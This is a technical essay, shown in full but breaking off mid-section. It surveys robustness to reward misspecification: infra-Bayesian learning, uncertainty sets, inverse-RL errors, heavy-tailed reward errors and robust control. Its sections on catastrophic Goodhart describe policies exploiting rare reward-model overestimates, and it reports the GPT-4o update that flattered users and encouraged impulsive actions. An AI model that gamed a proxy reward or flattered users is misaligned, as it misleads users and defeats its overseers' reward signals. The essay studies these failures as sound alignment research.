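For a class of problems with linear structure, Kosoy gave an algorithm whose regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore falls to about a tenth when the learner plays a hundred times as many rounds. Appel and Kosoy improved the bound's dependence on the number of unknown parameters and extended the theory to tasks with several steps. For these tasks, they lowered the known bound on regret's growth from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$, which over a million episodes reduces that factor from 10,000 to 1,000.

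The method makes predictions with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. The market sets its odds to keep total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning, and the predictions must come to agree with every true hypothesis. But a prediction can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, the hypothesis may be that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, when the actual reward is 0.8 and the market steadily predicts 0.9. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

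Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a computer could run such a method in a reasonable time. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first positive answer for robust bandits, in a case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. Their simplest algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arm and outcome that it treats as possible:

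1. Choose the arm with the best worst-case reward over the outcomes in the ellipsoid.
2. Play it for a block of rounds and average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

The ellipsoid starts small, so the estimates are optimistic. Each block either yields roughly the reward the learner expected or enlarges the ellipsoid considerably, and such enlargements can happen only a logarithmic number of times. The learner never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could have produced but didn't. This version has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, and GPT-6 Astra improved the regret to $\sqrt{T}$ by ending a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong. Both versions run in polynomial time.

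The result is fragile, because the problem becomes NP-hard, and so almost certainly intractable at scale, if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations become slightly more complex. The simplex case is a natural one, since the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex. In all three cases planning is the hard part, so the problem stays hard even for a learner that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which planning is easy but learning is still hard.

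### Updating by scale and offset

In a bandit problem, only what the learner has found out carries over from one round to the next. Many other tasks require a plan that depends on later observations, and worst-case planning can then contradict itself. Suppose a city has two models of tomorrow's traffic. Both give a 50% chance of rain, and the city must choose plan A or plan B for rainy weather.

| | Value if dry | Plan A in rain | Plan B in rain |
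|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Today, plan A has an expected value of 5 under model 1 and 3 under model 2, and plan B has 7 and 2. The worst cases are 3 and 2, so the city should choose A. Suppose it then rains and the city conditions each model on this in the usual way. The worst cases are now 0 for plan A and 4 for plan B, so the city switches to B, although rain was one of the two cases it had planned for.

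*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, prevents this reversal. Each member of the set has a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and values a plan with return $f$ at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. When the agent observes an event $L$, it updates each member by

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\longmapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

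Here $L$ is 1 for histories consistent with the observation and 0 for the rest, $\mu L$ keeps only the consistent ones, and $g$ is the return function. The offset records what the agent would have received in the cases that didn't happen. In the example, rain leaves both models with a scale of one half, and gives model 1 an offset of 5 and model 2 an offset of 0. Plan A is again worth 5 and 3, and plan B 7 and 2, so the city keeps to plan A. (A final step rescales the values without changing their order.)

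If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every plan, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. With several members, the agent's choice when it rains depends on how it thinks a dry day would have gone. A maxmin agent has to accept this if it wants to keep to its plans, though some people will find it odd.

### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind. They began by confirming that it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent when given a single distribution.

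In the next task, arm 1 pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, arm 2 pays off with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change arbitrarily every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payoff. Its regret per round is at most 0.3, whereas a Bayesian agent whose prior favors arm 1 can have a regret of 0.5. The comparison was weak, though, because each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't minimize the largest possible regret, since pulling arm 2 at random five-eighths of the time would limit expected regret to about 0.19 per round.

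In the most informative task, one arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in risky worlds choosing the first arm occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability of either 99% or 1%. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

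| Worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Where most worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it kept choosing the arm with the lower reward. Both agents' hypotheses included the safe and the risky worlds, so the experiment tests how they handle a wrong prior, not the missing hypotheses that motivate the theory.

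The last task was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent left the dollar whenever the predictor was more than 55% accurate, which is the best policy. An agent that reasons only about what its choice can cause would take both boxes. The result shows that the method can handle an environment that responds to the agent's policy. However, the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

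The implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. Its regret also grows linearly with time, so it doesn't achieve the theoretical $\sqrt{T}$ rates.

### The reward is part of the rules

The methods so far don't address a wrong objective. In a robust bandit, the learner is given the function $r$ from the start, and only the outcomes are uncertain. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent likewise has many probability distributions but one utility function. If the city's reward omits drivers on a side street, the learner will choose the traffic light settings with the best guaranteed value for everyone else.

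To make the intended reward uncertain too, a designer could treat it as a hidden part of the outcome. Each hypothesis would then give every arm a credal set over pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is what the learner sees and $z$ is the intended reward, which it doesn't see. The best guaranteed value becomes

$$V^* = \max_x\; \min_{P \in h^*(x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{(y,z) \sim P}[z].$$

This is easy to write down, but the algorithms rely on calculating their reward from each outcome, which they could no longer do. Research on *partial monitoring* studies learners whose feedback needn't reveal their reward. But as Kosoy and Pathak explain, it compares the learner with the best action for the true environment, not with a guaranteed value. Someone would have to combine the two theories.

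The hypotheses would also have to connect the feedback to the intended reward. Suppose arm A is worth 1 and arm B −1 under one hypothesis, the values are reversed under another, and the feedback is the same under both. Because these rewards are exact opposites, the learner can't score above zero under both hypotheses, so its regret is at least $T$ under one of them. The designer could merge the two into a single hypothesis that leaves the values open. The learner could then achieve zero regret by choosing arms with a coin toss, but only because the best value it can guarantee falls to zero.

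A useful hypothesis would lie between these extremes. For the highway, it might be that residents pick the better of two recordings at least 60% of the time when traffic is ordinary, with nothing assumed about recordings of blocked ramps. The Bradley–Terry formula can't leave any comparison out, because it assigns a probability to every one. The designer wouldn't need to foresee blocked ramps, only to limit the hypothesis to the kind of traffic she had checked. She would still have to set a lowest possible reward for everything outside that kind of traffic, on the same scale as the other rewards, and that number would largely determine how cautious the controller is.

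Computation would be at least as hard with an uncertain reward as with a known one, because a known reward is a special case. Infra-Bayesian updating would need a further change. Bayes' rule doesn't involve the reward, so a Bayesian agent can correct its objective without revising its beliefs about the world. The infra-Bayesian rule uses the return function $g$ to update the offset at every observation. An agent that later learned that $g$ was wrong would have the old objective built into its beliefs, unless it had kept a separate offset for each return function it might adopt.

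## Can the uncertainty set contain the intended objective?

If the intended reward lies outside the uncertainty set, a worst-case guarantee does not limit how badly the system can perform on that reward. A designer can leave the intended reward out in several ways, and fixing one often introduces another.

### Situations the reference policy never visits

The correlation-based methods allow for any intended reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy over the situations the reference policy visits. Suppose one situation takes up a share $p$ of the reference policy's time. The intended reward there can be lower than the proxy suggests by up to about

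$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{\sqrt{p}}$$

standard deviations. At $r = 0.8$, this is 6 if the situation takes up 1% of the time and 600 if it takes up a millionth. If the reference policy never visits the situation, there is no limit.

In that last case, the set contains the intended objective only because it contains every possible objective, and a single visit could make the worst case infinitely bad.

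Data from the reference policy can't fill this gap. If 10,000 randomly chosen moments of human driving include no blocked ramp, the designer can be 95% confident that ramps are blocked less than 0.03% of the time. But the formula needs a *lower* limit on that share, and recordings without a blocked ramp can't provide one.

The best reply is to change the reference data. A city could stage blocked ramps in a simulator and ask residents to judge the recordings. If these recordings made up 1% of the reference data, and the proxy's correlation on that data were still 0.8, the possible error would fall from unlimited to 6 standard deviations. This works for any situation that somebody thinks to stage. For other situations, the designer can keep the agent close to the reference policy, as the chi-squared penalty does, and accept that the agent will never find out whether those situations were good.

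### Attributes missing from the objective

A designer who wants a smaller set can list the features that matter and leave only their weights uncertain. Liu and colleagues got positive worst-case returns only with this approach, but the set excludes the intended reward if that reward depends on a feature missing from the list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which such an omission can cause arbitrarily large harm.

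In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a robot's proxy objective mentions fewer than $L$ of them. The person's utility $W(s)$ rises with every attribute. A resource constraint $C(s) \le 0$ prevents all the attributes from rising indefinitely, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps increasing the proxy's value until it approaches the maximum possible.

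For example, let $x$ measure how well traffic moves on the highway and $y$ how well it moves on the ramp. Road space is limited, so $x + y \le 0$, and the city's utility is

$$W = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}.$$

The proxy counts only $x$. If the highway starts at $x = -1$ and the ramp at $y = 1$, utility is about −3.1. As the robot gives the highway more priority, utility rises to its maximum of −2 at $x = y = 0$. The robot then continues past that point, and utility falls to about −148 if the ramp's floor is −5, or about −22,000 if the floor is −10.

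Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every incomplete proxy of this kind, whatever algorithm the robot uses. For any utility level $w$, however low, optimization eventually brings utility to $w$ or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem holds exactly when the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } W(s) \ge w\}$$

is compact for every $w$. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are usually sufficient. If the city's utility were simply $x + y$, the condition would fail, because every loss on the ramp would produce an equal gain on the highway and the omission would cost nothing.

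The paper illustrates the theorem with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy can include only two of these. Whichever two they choose, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its current level, so any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge this is difficult when nobody has a list of the omitted attributes. In the second, the person replaces the proxy at regular intervals. By itself this guarantees very little, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy before the person can react. The max-min solution is therefore to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero.

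The second remedy works if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as doing so improves the proxy attributes. The person can then tell the robot which attributes matter most at the moment and update the list as conditions change. Each step is guaranteed to be an improvement if the robot moves slowly enough and doesn't interfere with the updates. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, at least in the model.

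The theorem is most serious for sets built from a list of features. A correlation-based set doesn't need a complete list, because it can include rewards that depend on attributes nobody has named. It still has the weakness described above, since an omitted attribute may vary very little in the reference data but a great deal after training.

### A wrong model of people

A designer can infer what matters from behavior instead of listing it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain a person's actions. It requires a behavioral model, a rule for how rewards produce actions. The simplest model assumes that people act optimally. Another, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often, with a parameter for how consistently they do so.

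No such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask how far a small error in the model can throw off the inferred reward. To measure the difference between two rewards, they use a *STARC metric*, which takes three steps:

1. Remove differences that can't affect how a reward ranks policies. For example, paying a bonus earlier and deducting its equivalent later, after allowing for discounting, leaves the ranking unchanged. From all the versions of a reward that differ only in such ways, choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
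2. Divide that reward by its length, so that its scale doesn't matter.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

If $\theta$ is the angle between the two standardized rewards, the distance is

$$d = \sin(\theta/2).$$

It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Up to constant factors, it also determines the worst possible regret from optimizing one reward in place of the other.

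Skalse and Abate's results use a threshold of 0.5. They describe rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula the angle between them is 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart. The threshold is still meaningful because opposite rewards are 1 apart. If a person would behave the same way under two opposite rewards, any single reward the learner infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. A learner whose error isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5 may therefore have failed to rule out either of two opposite goals.

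Skalse and Abate prove that this happens when the learner has the wrong discount factor, however small the error. Suppose a driver can go straight home or stop at a shop on the way, and stopping adds $0.9x$ to the reward for the first leg of the trip and subtracts $x$ from the reward for the second. If the driver's discount factor is 0.9, these cancel, so the driver's choices reveal nothing about $x$. At a discount factor of 0.91, their discounted sum is $-0.01x$. This is −10 if $x$ is 1,000 and +10 if $x$ is −1,000, which could easily outweigh everything else about the trip.

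The same is true if the learner is wrong about how actions affect the world. On a slippery grid, for example, a step to the right might go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another deducts 1 point for a straight move and gives 2 for a diagonal one. Both average 1 point on the slippery grid, but if the ground is dry and every step goes straight, a step to the right earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 under the second.

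Some errors are less harmful. A Boltzmann model can be wrong about how consistently people choose without changing the ranking of policies, because that mistake affects only the scale of the inferred reward. The two theorems matter little for standard RLHF, where people compare single answers and there is no discounting. They matter more for methods that learn from longer sequences of actions.

A good objection to these theorems is that they consider only the worst case. One pair of confusable rewards is enough to count as a failure, even if one of them is implausible, such as a reward in which a person visits a shop for a 900-point bonus that a later penalty almost exactly cancels. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out such rewards, for example by assuming that the true reward is simple, might avoid some of the negative results. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward.

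More data and better behavioral models also help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work in which observing people in several environments made the reward less ambiguous, and an experiment in which more accurate behavioral models produced smaller errors. Learning the behavioral model and the reward together from the same data is less promising. The paper cites a proof that degenerate solutions are always available to a learner that prefers simple explanations. The same actions could come from a competent person pursuing one goal or a hopelessly incompetent person pursuing its opposite.

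A designer could instead include every reward that fits the behavior under any discount factor between, say, 0.85 and 0.95. This set would contain the driver's true reward, but also arbitrarily large positive and negative values of $x$. To get a useful worst case, the designer would have to limit the size of $x$, and they can't infer that limit from the driver's behavior.

### Errors with heavy tails

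Even a proxy that is right on average can be dangerous if it occasionally gives an enormous score to something worthless. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied whether the usual KL penalty protects against this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the proxy reward is $V + X$, where $V$ is the intended reward and $X$ is the error.

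The answer depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. Suppose the reference policy's answers have an error above $t$ with some tiny probability, and a new policy raises that probability to $1/t$. This increases the average proxy reward by about 1 or more, however large $t$ is. The table shows how far this change moves the policy from the reference policy when the original probability was $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed) and when it was $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed).

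| Size of error $t$ | New probability | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Chi-squared divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.67 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Gaining about 1 point requires a KL divergence of nearly 1 with the light tail, but with the heavy tail the required divergence shrinks toward zero. The policy can therefore make the proxy reward as high as it likes while remaining almost identical to the reference policy, and the intended reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

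They also prove that if the error and the intended reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the intended reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the best policy's intended reward grow without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. They also point out that training might never find the catastrophic policies even when they exist, and that a bounded reward would rule them out.

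Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion, to see which kind of tail their scores have. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

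Because random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only about 2 points above the Llama model's average. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a very small gain for that much divergence. This is encouraging, but two reward models are a small sample, and the scores measure the sum of $V$ and $X$ instead of the error itself.

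The search also shows that formal coverage can guarantee very little for a language model. The Llama model could in principle write the overrated sequence, but only with a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. With a probability that small, the coverage formula would allow an error with about 290 digits.

The last column of the table suggests using chi-squared divergence as a remedy. It increases as the error grows, so a policy can't exploit this heavy tail while keeping the divergence small. In general, a policy's gain from the error is at most the error's standard deviation under the reference policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The protection therefore requires a finite standard deviation and would fail for an even heavier tail, such as $1/t^{1.5}$. The correlation-based methods already assume a finite standard deviation, since correlation is undefined without one.

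Choosing the best of $n$ sampled answers is another protection, because it can't make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that if the probability of a reward above $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to constants, the expected reward grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. Values of $\theta$ below 1 allow some heavy tails. At $\theta = 0.5$, going from a thousand samples to a million multiplies the bound by only four.

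But light tails aren't enough to make best-of-$n$ safe. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each follow a normal distribution. Right answers score higher on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$), but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). More samples help at first and then hurt, because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The two groups' best scores become about equal when the number of samples reaches roughly $n^\star$, where

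$$\ln n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, $n^\star$ is only 7. The problem arises because the error depends on whether the answer is right, not because of heavy tails, since normal distributions have light tails. The positive theorem assumes independence, which excludes such errors.

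*Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures tails separately for each prompt, using rewards between 0 and 1. Rewards in a bounded range can't have heavy tails in the sense used by Kwa and colleagues. The paper instead calls a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to the maximum. A developer who reads that a reward model has heavy tails therefore needs to check which definition applies.

### Mistakes that most raters share

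Under Huber's model, a mistake that most raters share isn't contamination, so robust statistics will reproduce it.

Trimming can even strengthen a mistake that most raters make. Suppose 100 labels compare an answer that praises a bad business plan with one that points out its flaws, and 70 of them favor the praise. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the flattering answer a lead of 0.85 points. A trimmed fit that discards the 10% of labels least probable under the model will remove 10 that favor the honest answer. The flattering answer then has 70 of the remaining 90 labels, and its lead grows to 1.25 points.

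*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case at OpenAI. An update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in small-scale trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release evaluations included no specific test for sycophancy, and it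 released the update.

No outlier filter would have caught this. The ratings were probably sincere, and they accurately measured whether users liked an answer. The error was treating them as a measure of whether the answer was good for users. A correlation-based set would have had the same problem if OpenAI had estimated $r$ from more user ratings, because the proxy would have correlated very well with those ratings.

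The best available reply is to collect a different kind of evidence, such as expert reviews or users' opinions a month later. Two other options require somebody to suspect a particular bias first. The designer can expand the uncertainty set to include rewards that penalize that bias, or she can use a partial specification that trusts raters on most questions but assumes nothing about their judgments of praise.

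### Pessimism when the truth is in the set

Even if the uncertainty set contains the intended reward, a cautious rule may fail to find an acceptable answer. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) give an example in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, in which a model chooses among several sampled answers, each either good or bad. A pessimistic learner keeps every reward function that fits its training data and accepts an answer only if it is good under all of them.

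In their example, every prompt has the same two possible answers, A and B. On all prompts except one, A is definitely good and B may or may not be. On the exceptional prompt, B is definitely good and A may or may not be. The learner doesn't know which prompt is the exception.

Any new prompt might be the exceptional one, so only A is acceptable under some of the remaining reward functions and only B under others. The pessimistic learner therefore rejects both. Yet choosing A on every unfamiliar prompt would be wrong on at most one prompt in the infinite list. If the exceptional prompt is common, it will probably appear in the training data, and if it is rare, the mistake will hardly matter.

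Pessimism does work in another example from Hanneke and colleagues, where the answers have a known order and the good ones always come first. The learner can then safely choose the earliest answer in the sample. For the general case, they train a model to tell which of two answers is good when only one is. They hold a tournament among the sampled answers and choose the one with the most wins. With enough data and samples, this succeeds with high probability whenever any method could, assuming the true reward is in the set.

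The pessimistic rule in this example is harsher than necessary because it takes the worst reward for each answer separately. A max-min policy that may randomize would choose A or B with equal probability, and since at least one of them is always good, it would succeed at least half the time. Choosing A succeeds almost every time, but to do that the learner has to give up protection on each individual prompt and accept a small average risk.

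### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, for a sufficiently capable agent, a designer would need a prohibitive amount of information to specify one good objective. If they are right, the designer can't avoid the difficulty of getting the set right by specifying a single objective instead.

In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designer fixes a proxy reward for outcomes before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and maximizes the proxy. An ignorant agent that acts at random does little harm because it lacks competence. A capable agent with a random objective does very badly because it rearranges the world to suit that objective. A result counts as catastrophic in this model if its value is below a chosen threshold $V^\dagger$ between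 the values these two agents achieve.

Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that the proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the intended reward $r^*$ to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \epsilon\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is close to the value of optimizing a random objective, and the divergence is between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\epsilon$. The divergence grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other factor, $p_{\text{att}}$, is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried. If each outcome is seldom achievable, the designer has to identify many safe outcomes so that at least one will be achievable.

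With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the divergence is about 4 bits. If no outcome can be achieved with probability above one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. A dataset of 160,000 comparisons has only 160,000 bits of labels. But a reward model built on a pretrained language model also draws on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains a lot of information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures for a coding agent, as illustrations rather than measurements. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might need millions or billions of outcomes.

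The theorem also assumes that the intended rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, someone who learns that blocking a ramp for an hour is bad learns nothing about blocking it for 61 minutes. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes, with identical rewards within each group and independent rewards between groups. The bound then depends on how achievable the groups are. If one group is "leave things roughly as they are" and the agent can almost always achieve it, the bound falls to a few bits.

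These results don't directly rule out planning against a set of rewards. The theorem requires the designer to fix the proxy without knowing the environment, whereas the worst reward in a set depends on what the agent can do in that environment. Marklund and colleagues also prove that optimizing a proxy with very little information can do better than having no information, if the agent optimizes it gently enough. They recommend updating the objective as the agent works, as do Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

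### Testing whether a set is wide enough

A designer can test an uncertainty set by checking it against the intended reward in particular situations. These should be situations the trained policy visits, because training may have led the agent away from those the reference policy visits. If a person judges 100 of them, chosen at random, and every judgment is consistent with the set, the designer can be 95% confident that the set is wrong in fewer than 3% of the situations the trained policy visits.

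That may not be enough, because in the last row of the heavy-tail table the policy exploits the error in only one answer in a thousand. A random sample of 100 answers would miss the exploit about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of including at least one would take about 3,000 answers. Checking the answers with the highest proxy scores first is more efficient, since an exploit raises the average proxy score only if its own proxy score is high.

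The judgments also have to come from a source that doesn't share the proxy's errors. More thumbs-up ratings would have confirmed that people liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, but the expert testers noticed a problem. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a test of reward tails for best-of-$n$ selection as a pre-deployment audit, which likewise requires independent ground truth.

Designers could also practice in simulators where someone else knows the intended reward. They would write a proxy and an uncertainty set, then check whether the set contained the intended reward. If it did in only 12 of 20 attempts, they would know to draw wider sets. This would measure how well they anticipate their own mistakes, although a simulator's intended reward is much simpler than what people want from a general-purpose assistant.

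All these tests can refute a set more easily than they can confirm it. One situation with an impossible reward is enough to show that the set is too narrow, but a set that passes has been tested only on the situations that one policy produced. If the designer widens the set and trains again, the new policy will produce different situations, so the designer has to repeat the tests after each round of training.

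## What does robustness cost in performance?

A wider uncertainty set is more likely to contain the intended reward, but it usually lowers nominal performance. The loss can range from trivial to the entire gain from training. Where theory gives exact figures, the first increases in robustness tend to lower performance only slightly, while the last ones lower it severely.

### Precision on clean data

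Statisticians use *efficiency* to measure how much precision a robust estimator loses. On clean normal data, the mean is the most precise estimator and the median has an efficiency of 64%, so the median of 100 honest noise ratings is about as precise as the mean of 64. The 64% figure follows from the influence function. With many data points, an estimate's variance is the average squared influence of a point divided by the number of points. Each rating moves the median by about 1.25 standard deviations per unit of weight, so the median's efficiency is $1/1.25^2 = 0.64$. A city that uses the median can make up the loss by collecting 57% more ratings.

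Huber's own estimator costs much less. It treats ratings near the center as the mean does but caps the influence of distant ones. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of honest ratings, the estimate $T$ solves

$$\sum_i \psi\!\left(\frac{x_i - T}{\sigma}\right) = 0, \qquad \psi(z) = \max(-k, \min(k, z)).$$

With the cap $k$ at 1.345, the efficiency is 95%. When 10% of the ratings are arbitrary, the worst-case bias is about 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for the median. The city therefore gets most of the available protection and loses 5 percentage points of efficiency. Using the median to get the rest would lower efficiency by another 31 percentage points.

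### A conservation law for feedback

In control engineering, a mathematical law fixes part of the price. Let $L$ again be the factor by which a sine wave changes on one trip around the loop. The *sensitivity function* is

$$S(j\omega) = \frac{1}{1 + L(j\omega)}.$$

Its size shows what feedback does to a disturbance at each frequency. If it is 0.1, feedback shrinks the disturbance to a tenth, and if it is 2, feedback doubles it. A high peak also means a fragile loop, because $1/|S|$ is the distance between $L$ and the danger point $-1$. The *Bode sensitivity integral*, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, is

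$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i).$$

The $p_i$ are the loop's unstable poles, whose real parts are the rates at which its response would grow without feedback. If there are none, the total is zero, so reducing sensitivity at some frequencies increases it at others. For example, a controller that cuts disturbances tenfold between 0 and 1 radian per second might amplify them by 29% between 1 and 10. If the plant is unstable, the total is positive, and the increases must outweigh the reductions.

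The LQR inequality $|1 + L| \ge 1$ means that the controller never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. This is consistent with the law, which applies only if $L$ falls off faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. An LQR loop falls off as $1/\omega$, which assumes sensors and actuators that respond perfectly to signals of any speed. Nobody can build such hardware, so a real controller can't have the LQR margins without amplifying disturbances at some frequencies. In the one-state highway example with a gain of 3, the integral is $-\pi/2$, and adding a lag to the sensor, however short, raises it to $\pi$.

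Stein's *Respect the Unstable* (2003), the text of a 1989 lecture, calls the quantity in the integral "dirt" and compares the control engineer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. The engineer also has limited room to move it, because real hardware behaves predictably only up to some frequency, the *available bandwidth*, and all useful shaping of $S$ has to happen below that.

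Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental airplane with forward-swept wings. In some conditions its unstable pole was at 6 radians per second, so without control a small pitch error would double about every 0.12 seconds. If the controller must perform well up to a frequency $\Omega_1$ and the available bandwidth is $\Omega_a$, the lowest possible peak for an idealized sensitivity curve is

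$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\pi p + \Omega_1}{\Omega_a}\right).$$

With $p = 6$, $\Omega_1 = 3$ and $\Omega_a = 40$, the peak is about 1.7. Stein could get a phase margin of at most 35 degrees from such a curve, but the military specification required 45. Several teams had used modern design software to search for a better controller, and they agreed only late in the project that the limit was real. The airplane flew under an exemption from the specification.

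The law is exact, but applying it to a particular machine takes judgment. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer rechecked the X-29 analysis for NASA with detailed models and found that the bandwidth of 40 was about right. Stein had attributed that figure to airframe bending and computer speed, but Grauer attributes it mainly to the actuators and the control law, so the limit depends partly on the controller. For the X-59, a newer supersonic airplane, the same method gave pessimistic results, while direct checks found acceptable margins. Grauer concludes that the method is useful for insight but too imprecise for design.

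### The price of a smaller worst case

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines how much performance a robust controller loses under ordinary conditions, which the Bode integral doesn't show. The paper considers a plant that faces both random noise and an adversary whose disturbances have limited average power. The best controller for this plant is an H-infinity controller with a bound $\gamma$ that depends on the noise and the adversary's power limit. To measure the performance loss, the paper removes the adversary and compares this controller with LQR in the noise alone.

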